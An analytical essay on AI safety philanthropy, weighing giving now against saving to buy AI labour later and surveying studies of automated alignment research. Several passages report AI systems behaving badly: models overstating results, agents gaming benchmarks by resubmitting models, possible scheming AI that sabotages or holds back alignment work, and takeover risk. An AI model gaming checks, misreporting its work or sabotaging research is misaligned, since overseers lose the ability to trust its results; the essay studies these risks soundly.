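The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the year's funding. Taken literally, this means a year with $2 billion of giving achieves as much in total as a year with $1 trillion. Logarithmic returns within each year give a similar answer, but the advantage of giving now shrinks quickly if returns diminish more slowly. The table compares adding $1 billion to others' $1 billion now with adding $10 billion to their $1 trillion later.

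| How the good done in a year depends on the year's funding | Good done by giving now, relative to waiting |
|---|---|
| Impact proportional to the donor's share | 50 |
| Logarithm of total funding | 70 |
| Square root of total funding | 2.6 |
| Proportional to total funding | 0.1 |

Manifund's argument also depends on each year having its own opportunities. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, only the total amount of work done before AI arrives matters, so $10 billion later is better than $1 billion now, provided that the money arrives in time and can still buy research. Manifund's assumption is more reasonable for elections, which happen on fixed dates, and for research whose results other people need before they can start.

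Chuzeville thinks the whole AI safety field could use less than $1 billion even in 2028, so it is also doubtful that anyone could spend an extra $1 billion this year at close to the usual quality. Manifund replies that donors should look beyond existing charities. It expects spending of $20 billion on the 2026 US election, and it suggests buying Hampshire College and putting $100 million into its own regranting programme, which gives individuals a budget to make grants. These ideas show that a donor could spend the money quickly, but the election figure covers spending by every side on every issue, so it is not an estimate of how much a donor worried about AI could usefully add.

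### If the money never comes or goes elsewhere

Suppose a small donor is choosing between giving in 2027 and giving in 2028, and her impact is proportional to her share of AI safety funding. If Chuzeville's scenario comes true, a dollar in 2028 will do about 6% as much good as a dollar in 2027. If there is a 50% chance that the new money never comes and funding stays the same, the expected figure rises to 53%, and her money would have to return 89% in one year to make waiting worthwhile. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the new money won't come, a return of about 10% is enough.

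Trammell discussed a similar case in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. A two-thirds chance that new donors will make a long-term fund almost useless would cut the fund's expected value to a third. He did not expect this to decide whether to spend now or later, because he was comparing the loss with a century or more of investment growth. A donor investing for only three years would need a return of 44% a year to make up for it.

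A donor who saves in case the new money fails to arrive should avoid keeping her savings in AI shares. If those shares crash, the expected donors will have less to give and her gift will be needed more, but her savings will have lost value too.

The money might also arrive but go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's first $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, for purposes such as training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists another $9.5 million in grants from the same fund and $50 million more for 2026. The $1 billion also has to cover life sciences, jobs, and community programmes as well as AI resilience. If it were split equally, AI resilience would receive $250 million. That would be a large sum for AI safety but a small part of the headline figure, and some of it may go to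 work that people in the field would not count as safety.

Some kinds of work may stay short of money even if the field as a whole becomes well funded. An organisation that tests AI companies' models may not want to depend on those companies' shareholders for money. A foundation whose wealth is in OpenAI shares may be reluctant to fund campaigns that would restrict OpenAI. If the funding that such projects can raise and accept is unlikely to grow, the share-of-funding argument gives donors no reason to hurry, although an upcoming election or the early arrival of advanced AI might.

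### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money that an organisation or field can spend well in a given period. In December 2025, the donor Jeff Kaufman argued for giving early so that organisations could absorb the money coming later. This is a reason to give early even if the impact of money does not depend on shares of funding.

A hypothetical organisation can increase its budget by at most 50% a year without its work getting worse. It will spend $10 million this year, or $15 million with an extra gift. After this year, plenty of money is available, and only the 50% limit restricts its growth.

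| Year | Budget without the gift | Budget with the gift | Extra money put to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Next year | $15 million | $22.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Year after next | $22.5 million | $33.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Three years from now | $33.8 million | $50.6 million | $16.9 million |

A gift of $5 million lets the organisation use about $36 million more of other people's money over the next three years. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving in each of those years, the expected amount is still $22 million. A donor who waited until money was plentiful could not have the same effect, because the organisation would already have as much as it could use.

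This is the usual argument for capacity building, with later donors' money in place of recruits' careers, and it has the same weaknesses. The $36 million is a gain only to the extent that it would otherwise have gone unspent or paid for something worse. And the early gift helps only if a lack of money is limiting growth this year. If the organisation can't find research leads or managers, an extra $5 million may leave it no better prepared.

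New organisations also need time to work out what to do and to build trust, as Manifund points out, and donors need practice. MacAskill partly shares this concern. According to Forethought, he worries that his case for waiting might fail if expanding philanthropy depends on a series of lessons from real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up.

Forethought also notes that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. In Trammell's game, by contrast, small patient donors gain the most from waiting, because they expect richer funders to spend too early and run out of money. A small donor to AI safety in 2026 has reason to expect richer funders to start too late. A small donor can also give everything to a few good projects before they get crowded, while someone with billions would soon run out of such projects.

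### Work that AI companies would pay for

AI companies fund safety research too, and some of it pays for itself. A model that follows instructions and does not attack other people's computers is easier to sell and less likely to lead to lawsuits. A company interested only in profit would fund such research until an extra dollar spent on it brought in no more than an extra dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a donor pays for some of that research, the company can spend less on it and put the savings into capabilities.

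A donor therefore has to ask what the company would have done without the donation, and when. If it would have paid for the same study a year later, the donation only makes the study happen a year earlier. That could be valuable if AI is close or if other research is waiting for the results, but it is worth much less than the whole study. Incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face also give companies stronger commercial reasons to spend on safety, so companies may soon pay for work that only donors would fund today.

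An AI company's safety research might not be as good as the research a donor would fund. Companies have a commercial incentive to fix the problems that customers notice, while a researcher who cares about catastrophic risk might look for problems that customers don't notice. The case for donors funding work early is strongest where companies have little to gain from it, such as independent tests of their models or methods for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. Organisations doing this work also need time to grow before they can use large sums.

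## Saving money to buy AI labour later

Organisations working on AI safety grow slowly, largely because the people they need are scarce. In July 2026, MacAskill and Davidson argued that if AI is about to remove that limit, a large donor should keep most of their money in AI investments until the intelligence explosion and then spend it on AI labour, meaning research and other work by AI systems, which customers buy as computing time.

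### The argument for waiting

The argument, as Forethought summarises it, has four premises:

1. Returns: the stock market underestimates AI, so a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100.
2. Substitution: AI will be able to replace scarce staff, which will end the hiring problems that make organisations hard to expand.
3. A usable period: for some time, donors will be able to buy this labour and still influence events with it.
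4. No deadline: money will therefore remain useful after AGI arrives, and donors don't have to spend it beforehand.

If savings grow tenfold and the price of research falls to a tenth, a donor who waits can buy a hundred times as much research. MacAskill would still fund the best current opportunities, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For a donor with $10 billion, the 5% in his draft is $500 million before the end of 2029, while the 30–50% that Manifund prefers is $3–5 billion. His draft recommends giving much more slowly than foundations that spend only the legal minimum, which he put at 5% of their endowment each year, or about 15% over three years.

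MacAskill and Davidson would use AI labour to speed up research in some fields ahead of others, which they call "differential intellectual development". Their examples include defence against biological attacks, information security and AI interpretability. They also mention neglected fields that need little more than thinking, such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision).

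They also expect that when thinking becomes cheap, anything that depends on land, laboratories or machines will cost more by comparison, and patents will stop making sense. Large institutions will adapt slowly, so a faster donor could find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while. Such a donor might fund wider access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, which could otherwise go only to a small elite.

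### Tenfold and hundredfold returns

How extraordinary these returns would be depends on how soon the donor wants to spend the money.

| Years until the donor spends the money | Yearly return for a tenfold gain | Yearly return for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115% | 364% |
| 5 | 58% | 151% |
| 10 | 26% | 58% |

To return a hundredfold, a company worth $1 trillion today would need to grow to $100 trillion, which is close to the world's yearly output. Small companies can grow a hundredfold in an ordinary economy, but the largest could do so only if AI made the economy grow explosively.

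In May 2026, a commenter on Dickens's model of equal yearly gifts objected that it left out investment returns. The commenter thought it reasonable to expect 50–100% a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. They also calculated roughly that if AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will make up most of it after an intelligence explosion, investors in those industries will gain about thirtyfold over the coming decade.

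Dickens replied that a few excellent years are not evidence that more will follow. Stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to trail the market afterwards, and funds that beat the market have tended to fall back to average. An investor who expects AI shares to keep outperforming needs a reason why other investors, who can see the same record, haven't already pushed the price up. He accepted that AI shares might be a good investment, but he generally assumes a return of 5% a year after inflation.

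The commenter's second argument does offer such a reason, since most investors may not expect an intelligence explosion. But thirtyfold growth over ten years is only 41% a year, and it would have to happen in about five to eight years to match the commenter's range. An industry can also grow thirtyfold without its current shareholders gaining that much, because companies issue new shares to pay for growth and new companies take some of the market. If later investors eventually own half of the industry, today's owners gain fifteenfold.

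A commenter on Manifund argued that anyone who could earn such returns so easily should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. The commenter also objected to treating the return on AI investments as known and obviously higher than the return on giving, because both are extremely hard to model. This objection is fair against using 10 or 100 as a central estimate, but less persuasive against giving such returns some probability, since experienced forecasters underestimated recent AI progress and investors may have made the same mistake.

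Investors can be right about a technology and still have less money than they started with when they need it. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, notes that somebody who invested in 1995 would have gained 10% a year since, despite the crash that followed. At that rate a tenfold gain takes 24 years. He also relays a warning sign of a crash, that prices are still rising but more slowly than before, though he doesn't consider himself qualified to judge how serious it is. A donor whose shares triple and then lose 80% of their value ends up with 60% of the original sum, and if AI arrives just afterwards, the shares have no time to recover.

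A high average return can also depend on a small chance of a very large gain. An investment with a 10% chance of a hundredfold return and a 90% chance of losing everything has an average return of tenfold. Most other donors to AI safety would become rich in the same 10% of cases, so the money would arrive when extra funding was least needed.

### What AI labour will cost

Money can do little for an organisation that can't find anyone to hire, but full automation would change that. The economist Phil Trammell argued on Forethought's *ForeCast* in March 2026 that full automation makes capital and labour "gross substitutes", which roughly means that when capital gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on it and a smaller share on labour. A donor could then pay for more computing instead of competing for the same few researchers.

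Partial automation would help much less. An article in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter on data bottlenecks points out that AI systems could do a huge amount of work and still judge badly without human direction. People might leave all the execution to AI and spend ten times as long on planning and priorities. Experienced research leads would then still be scarce, although each could direct far more work.

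The author expects the need for data to delay the automation of most jobs only briefly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI could learn from about 300 years of experience. Learning a role that only one person performs would take longer, because AI would have to shadow that person. Companies might also refuse to share their data. Even so, the author guesses that AI will learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster.

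That estimate is a problem for MacAskill and Davidson. Grantmakers and people who negotiate with governments have unusual roles, and charities face less pressure to automate than companies do. A donor might therefore be able to buy excellent AI programmers during the intelligence explosion but have to wait until it was over for AI that could run a foundation.

The price will also depend on how much other buyers want the same computing. The cost of a piece of research is the amount of computing it takes multiplied by the price of computing. If better software cuts the amount by a factor of 100 while competing AI companies bid the price up tenfold, the research becomes only ten times cheaper.

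Another Forethought article, by James Tillman, gives a reason to expect such bidding. Some recent models keep improving at a task when they use far more computing on it than they did in training. A company might therefore find it worthwhile to spend 100 or 10,000 times as much on an important task, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. Donors could buy better answers in the same way, but Tillman expects this to work best where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. Population ethics needs no laboratory, but it will be much harder to tell whether an AI system is making progress on it.

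This competition also means that a donor can't simply multiply a hundredfold return by a hundredfold fall in prices. AI companies and chip owners profit most when customers pay a lot for AI labour. If competition makes it cheap, a large part of the gain goes to customers instead of shareholders. High returns and low prices could both happen if AI made the economy grow enormously, but a donor should not assume the best case for each.

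### Whether outsiders will be able to buy it

Companies sell access to powerful models today, including some they consider dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181* (August 2026) that OpenAI had classified its Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity and was still planning a wide release. But during an intelligence explosion, a company might gain more by using its best model for its own research than by selling it, or a government might restrict access. A donor would then have to buy an older model, which could matter a great deal if each new version was much better than the last.

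In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe, but none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to this. Competition might make it very hard to divert that labour from making AI more capable. If the companies carry out these plans, they will pay for much of the technical safety research that donors had in mind. Otherwise, they may not leave donors enough computing power to make up for the missing research.

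Donors would have a clearer role in areas the companies are likely to neglect. Cotra's list of jobs for AI labour includes adapting political institutions and improving how people make decisions together. A donor could probably do some of this with a model a few months behind the best one.

It is still uncertain whether donors could spend billions of dollars this way. Chuzeville thinks the AI safety field will still be unable to use $1 billion well in 2028, so a fund of $10 billion or more would need uses that mostly don't exist yet. Donors could spend almost any sum on computing for safety research, but the last billion might not achieve much. Someone who thinks AI labour will be extremely important can therefore still favour giving more now, because other donors may already hold more money than anyone will be able to spend well on it.

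### Crunch time

The period when AI labour could make the most difference is often called crunch time. It starts when AI automates AI research and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. Cotra thinks it could last a year or less.

A donor who waited until AI reached human level would have to spend extremely fast. A foundation that spends $10 billion in a year gives away about $27 million a day. In an illustration from the article on data bottlenecks, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. To spend $10 billion in those five months, the foundation would have to give away about $67 million a day.

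Late spending could still achieve a lot. Cook and Corlouer's model assumes that funders can spend their remaining capital after an unmistakable warning of AGI, and that safety research may then achieve more per dollar than before. MacAskill and Davidson could add that AI staff will be able to find and check projects much faster than people can. MacAskill even suggests that a donor could have "some aligned AI" run their foundation.

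Manifund objects that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment amounts to letting AI take over. It would prefer that donors spend money while people still have power, and expand the use of today's AI, which can already do many tasks. A foundation could keep people in charge of its goals and have them review every large grant, but then it could spend only as fast as they could review grants. And if the purpose of the money is to make AI trustworthy, the foundation can't assume it already has a trustworthy AI to run its work. That problem is smaller for a foundation that wants to spread the benefits of AI after other people have made it safe.

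A commenter under Manifund's post quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks the proposal is "bonkers". He believes anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible on making it go well. By the time the savings are ready, he argues, people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be winning. If they are winning, funding will be plentiful and the best chances to help will have passed. He accepts hedging between different futures, but not investing in AI to give more later.

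Mowshowitz's argument leaves out the months in which the outcome is still open, which is when MacAskill and Davidson want to spend most of the money. So they disagree partly about how long this period will last. Cook comes closer to Mowshowitz's conclusion. He thinks that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI, and that donors should therefore give more aggressively.

Donors therefore don't have to spend every dollar before AI arrives, but some projects need money sooner. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that some charitable work takes a long time to produce results. The commenter who quoted Mowshowitz adds the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building trial versions of factories. The commenter wants this work finished well before AGI, because the danger of nuclear war and pandemics would be much greater around that time. A donor who saved all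 their money until AGI was close would be too late to fund this work.

Giving on this scale may also take practice that AI labour can't speed up. MacAskill and Manifund both raise this worry, and Manifund names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of a donor who expanded quickly.

### Risks of holding the money

Donors may also change their minds while they wait. Dickens estimated that individuals abandon their values at a rate of 10% a year, which gives a donor a 73% chance of keeping the same values after three years and a 59% chance after five. This reduces an expected tenfold return to about seven or six times the original sum, which doesn't defeat the argument for saving if the returns are real. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could irrevocably give their money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. That would protect the money from a donor's later change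 of mind, but a constitution written in 2026 might define the intelligence explosion badly or forbid the kind of spending that turns out to be needed.

They also worry that very fast spending might distort the field or attract people who are only after the money, and that a much richer world might have worse opportunities for philanthropists.

The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors in US politics. *we need unhobbled donors* notes that each person can give at most $7,000 directly to a campaign, so a candidate's funding depends heavily on the number of donors. Someone who skips the 2026 election and multiplies her savings by ten can't give ten times as much to a candidate in 2028. The post also argues that today's grants determine which organisations later donors will expand, and that even a modest grant can affect this.

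Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the danger. The size of this effect depends on what the donor buys. A donor who buys existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, though a higher share price lets it raise funds more cheaply. A donor who invests in a private company's funding round pays for its research and computing. Suppose donors put $10 billion into AI shares, and AI companies spend $1 billion more as a result. If the industry spends $500 billion a year, this is an increase of 0.2% for one year, which would make AI arrive less than a day earlier even if progress sped up in proportion.

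For ordinary shares, then, this is probably a minor drawback. It could be serious if a donor provides early funding to a company that later leads the field. A donor whose fortune depends on AI companies may also be less willing to support laws that would slow them down, which could do more damage than the investment itself.

### Preventing catastrophe or improving what follows

A commenter noticed that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the conversation with Davidson. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, thinks this explains much of his disagreement with Mowshowitz. As she understands him, MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. Aiming for the best of them could then be worth more than preventing extinction, and it might be clearer how to influence the result once the intelligence explosion has started.

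MacAskill's estimates for Forethought, made with Mia Taylor, show how strong this effect is. He estimated that a future without an AI takeover would achieve about 7% of the best possible value if companies automate AI research in 2035. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, eliminating it would raise the future's expected value by 25%, while raising the 7% to 14% would double it. But if a surviving civilisation would achieve 90% of the best possible value, even a perfect outcome would add only 11%, so preventing a takeover would matter more.

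The two aims also differ in what a donor loses by waiting. If AI takes over before the savings are spent, a donor who wanted to prevent the takeover has missed the chance. But a donor who wanted to improve the future if humanity survives has lost nothing by saving, because anything she funded earlier would have been worthless too. For her, the risk of waiting is that someone seizes power, or institutions become fixed, before her money can have any effect.

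### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can combine all of these premises. Let *R* be the factor by which savings grow and *F* the factor by which the price of research falls. Let *P* be the chance that the usable period exists and the donor can buy AI labour in it. A dollar spent today buys one unit of research, while a saved dollar buys *R* × *F* units with probability *P*. Saving is better when

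*R* × *F* × *P* > *V*

where *V* is the value of a unit of research today, compared with a unit during the usable period. If *V* is 1, and *R* and *F* are both 10, saving is better whenever *P* is above 1%. This is why the argument looks so strong at first sight.

But *V* is probably well above 1. Today's research still counts if the usable period comes, and if it never comes, today's research is all there is. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each unit is worth one divided by the total amount of research. If the total is *K* times as large with a usable period as without one, then

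*V* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *K*

The table shows how large *R* × *F* has to be for saving to be better.

| Chance that the period is usable | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 91 | 901 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 24 | 234 |
| 50% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 3.5 | 26 |

With tenfold returns and a tenfold fall in price, *R* × *F* is 100, which is enough to make saving better in most of the table. With an ordinary 5% annual return for three years and the same fall in price, it is about 12, and saving is better only if the period is likely to be usable or if other people won't do much more research in it.

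*P* depends on the donor's aim. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the period is usable, a 30% chance that AI takes over first and a 20% chance that people survive but the money comes too late. If *K* is 100, a donor who wants to prevent the takeover uses a *P* of 50% and needs *R* × *F* to exceed 101. A donor who wants to improve the future after survival can ignore the takeover cases, so her *P* is 50/70, or 71%, and she needs *R* × *F* to exceed only 41.

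The price of research turns out to matter less than the formula suggests, because cheap AI labour is cheap for everyone. Suppose other people spend *G* times as much on this research during the period as everybody spent before it. Then *K* is 1 + *G* × *F*, and if the price falls a lot, saving is better when roughly

*R* > *G* × (1 − *P*)/*P*

The condition no longer depends on the price. If others spend ten times as much as before, savings have to grow more than tenfold at a 50% chance, and more than 23-fold at a 30% chance. Cheap labour favours saving much more strongly if returns diminish slowly, because a large amount of research by others then hardly reduces the value of the donor's own research.

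A donor with billions of dollars also changes total spending, so she should usually divide her money instead of saving or spending all of it. Suppose she has $10 billion, others spend $3 billion on research before the period, and AI labour then becomes very cheap. With logarithmic returns, a 73% chance of a usable period and no other donors saving, she should spend 5% beforehand. If other donors are saving another $10 billion in the same investments, she should spend 32% beforehand. MacAskill's 5% and the lower end of Manifund's 30–50% could therefore both be right for people who agree about AI but disagree about how much other donors are saving.

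## What to do now if AI will do most of the research

A donor who expects AI labour to become cheap can save money to buy it later, but a researcher can't save her working hours. If AI systems will soon do a hundred times as much safety research as people have done, she has to ask which of this year's work will still matter.

### Adding or multiplying

Suppose people do 100 units of safety research before AI takes over most of the work, and AI then does 10,000. If the two simply add up, the human share is about 1% of the total. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, 100 units on top of 10,000 raised the chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points.

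Now suppose AI achieves more when people understand the problem better, because people choose the questions, direct the AI systems and judge their results. If the same 100 units of human research make all later AI research 10% more productive, they add 1,000 units and raise the chance of success by about 1 percentage point.

Gietelink Oldenziel drew this contrast in 2025, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, in reply to people who say that today's safety research matters little because most such research will happen at crunch time. He expected human experts to end up managing AI research students, and suggested that expertise built today could be worth ten times as much by then.

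| AI research done later | Gain from 100 units today, if research adds up | Gain from a 10% better starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 100 units (10%) | 100 units (10%) |
| 10,000 units | 100 units (1%) | 1,000 units (10%) |
| 100,000 units | 100 units (0.1%) | 10,000 units (10%) |

The tenfold, 10% and 100-to-1 figures are illustrations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. At that ratio, people still supply about a quarter of the working time, although an agent's workday may be worth more or less than a person's.

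Researchers could help decide between the models by giving the same AI to experts and beginners, then repeating the test with a better AI. The gap between the two groups should stay the same if the effects of AI and expertise add, and grow if they multiply. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot didn't vary expertise, so it doesn't show whether experts gained more than beginners from the better AI.

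### Tests with a score to improve

AI does best as a researcher when it can measure its own progress. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how well a weak AI model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Scores run from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 100%, where it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

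Their best method also worked on other tasks, with 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

A little human direction helped a lot in this test. Anthropic gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the copies settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 69%. Prescribing a detailed workflow hurt the results a lot. These results fit the multiplicative model, though another AI could perhaps have supplied the variety just as well.

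Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested human direction more directly. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in small AI models, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, and the improvement carried over to a hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

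For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150.

Chen and colleagues then compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which is the best evidence so far for the additive model. This result doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read the same human literature. People had also chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and these choices mattered. Agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise.

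### Tests with an open question

Agents have done much worse when they had no score to measure their progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for using AI models, and further credits for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

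The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them, but the agents' failure to use their time and money doesn't depend on the graders' opinions.

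Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested originality in another way. It asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best of these agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of originality.

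In a third study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents and people designed benchmarks together, and human direction was still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Human guidance therefore seems to add a lot in deciding what to measure, but little once a good measure exists.

These weaknesses are a poor basis for a four-year training plan. Most of the agents in these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

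### Why people may not be able to judge the results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people only need to build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, and that this AI can then help them work out how to align superintelligence. If he is right, today's research may determine whether the later AI research happens. In the example with 10,000 units, raising the chance of getting them by one percentage point adds 100 expected units, as much as the human research adds directly.

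Carlsmith lists several ways that automating alignment research could fail. The AI might be scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few good examples to train on. Companies might not devote enough effort, computing power or time to it.

He focuses most on how hard it is to judge what the AI produces, which varies with the type of research. Researchers can measure whether a model deceives people less often. Experiments on how a model works need more interpretation, but further experiments can expose mistakes, as they do in biology. Conceptual research, such as deciding which evidence would show that an AI is safe, often can't be tested in these ways. People can only think and argue about it, and they have a poor record of settling disputes that way.

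Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic, even about AI that isn't scheming. Developers train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones the reviewers miss. Copies of one model also share biases, as Trammell noted. Suppose ten studies find that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%, and more studies of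 the same kind would not reduce it.

In most sciences, later work corrects errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. A unit of AI research that nobody can check may therefore be worth much less than a unit of human research, which weakens the additive argument for waiting.

### Whether capabilities research speeds up first

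AI could make safety research much faster and still leave people worse off if it speeds up capabilities research sooner. One forecaster tried to predict which fields AI would speed up tenfold first. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and how much the work depends on computing. He averaged his own scores with those of several AI models and weighted each factor by its importance.

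Capabilities research scored higher on average, at 6.45 against 5.21. Building tools for AI agents scored highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. Capabilities researchers usually get clear feedback, and companies have more reason to automate their work.

The result is less robust than the averages suggest. Safety research's largest disadvantage is in feedback, but its lower need for computing offsets almost nine-tenths of that. Slightly more than doubling the weight on computing would put safety research ahead. The forecaster was quite unsure of his weights, though he found that leaving out the risk of scheming did not change the order.

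A commenter raised another problem for capabilities research. Once AI can do tasks that take weeks, developers may need weeks to tell whether a new version is better, while many safety experiments will still work with tasks that take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues expect the reverse for some dangers, because the most serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Both could be true of different kinds of safety research, so the averages are probably more misleading than informative.

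### Whether companies will assign AI to alignment

Dickens doubts that companies will use their AI researchers for safety even if they can. Most of the people companies employ now work on capabilities, and he expects the companies to divide their AI workers the same way. The leading company will have a rival a few months behind, so it will have the same excuse for putting capabilities first that it has now. Companies might say they will change course when AI becomes truly dangerous, but Dickens would believe this more readily if they put safety first today.

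One reply was that alignment's share of research might not have to change. If a company gives 5% of its research to alignment and AI multiplies all its research labour by 100, alignment also gets 100 times as much labour. Computing shortages may also hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. If alignment has a research exponent of 0.75 and capabilities research has one of 0.5, alignment speeds up about three times as much and gains on capabilities even at 5%.

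That reply answers the claim that a small share must fail, but 5% may still be too little. Alignment could start too far behind, or have the lower exponent because people can only check its results slowly. The person who replied also thought that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, but considered such a pause unlikely.

There is some evidence that companies will do part of this work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two of whom had positions at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This shows that a company can use AI this way, but one trial is not enough to predict how much of its computing it will set aside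 for such work.

### Grants that grow with the results

Outside funders could pay for some of this research. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes grants that start small and grow quickly if automated safety work succeeds. He thinks that if timelines are short, the field should be spending $1–50 billion a year on AI safety within two or three years, and that it couldn't spend that much just by hiring more people.

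| Stage | Total grant | For AI labour and computing | For staff and overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method scales | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Expand it | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Run it at full scale | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million |

The amounts are examples. Before the first grant, the funder and the organisation agree on a scaling condition, the evidence the organisation must produce to get more money. Hobbhahn suggests plotting a measure of safety against money spent. The measure might be the number of different, seriously harmful features that an automated search finds inside a model and a human expert confirms. To reach the final stage, the organisation might have to add four more points to the graph with little sign of diminishing returns. This could take as little as a few months.

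The promise of later money matters because few people would design a $100 million project if they expected funders to refuse it. The grants would also give donors something to fund before crunch time. Nine projects at the final stage would use more money than Chuzeville thinks the whole field could spend well in 2028.

The weak point is the measure, because an AI system could raise the score without making anything safer, for example by describing one harmful feature as ten. Hobbhahn accepts this risk and says that if AI systems end up gaming every measure for a programme, funders should probably stop the programme.

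However, gaming can be hard to spot on such a graph. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. If scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of 10 tries will typically be 1.5 standard deviations above it, the best of 100 will be 2.5 and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2. More money buys more tries, so the graph would keep rising even though the method had not improved. A funder should therefore retest each winning method on new data and keep a test that the AI never sees.

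Hobbhahn thinks the most promising areas are monitoring AI systems and automated searches for bad behaviour. He would also fund attempts to automate conceptual research, but expects many to fail early because current models are poor at it.

### Research that keeps its value

Better evaluation is valuable in both models. If only half of the 10,000 units of AI research are sound and people can't tell which half, a method that raises the sound share to 55% adds 500 sound units. Good benchmarks also increase sound research by turning a vague problem into one that AI can work on for days. Someone has to keep replacing them, because models become too capable for old tests and learn to exploit them.

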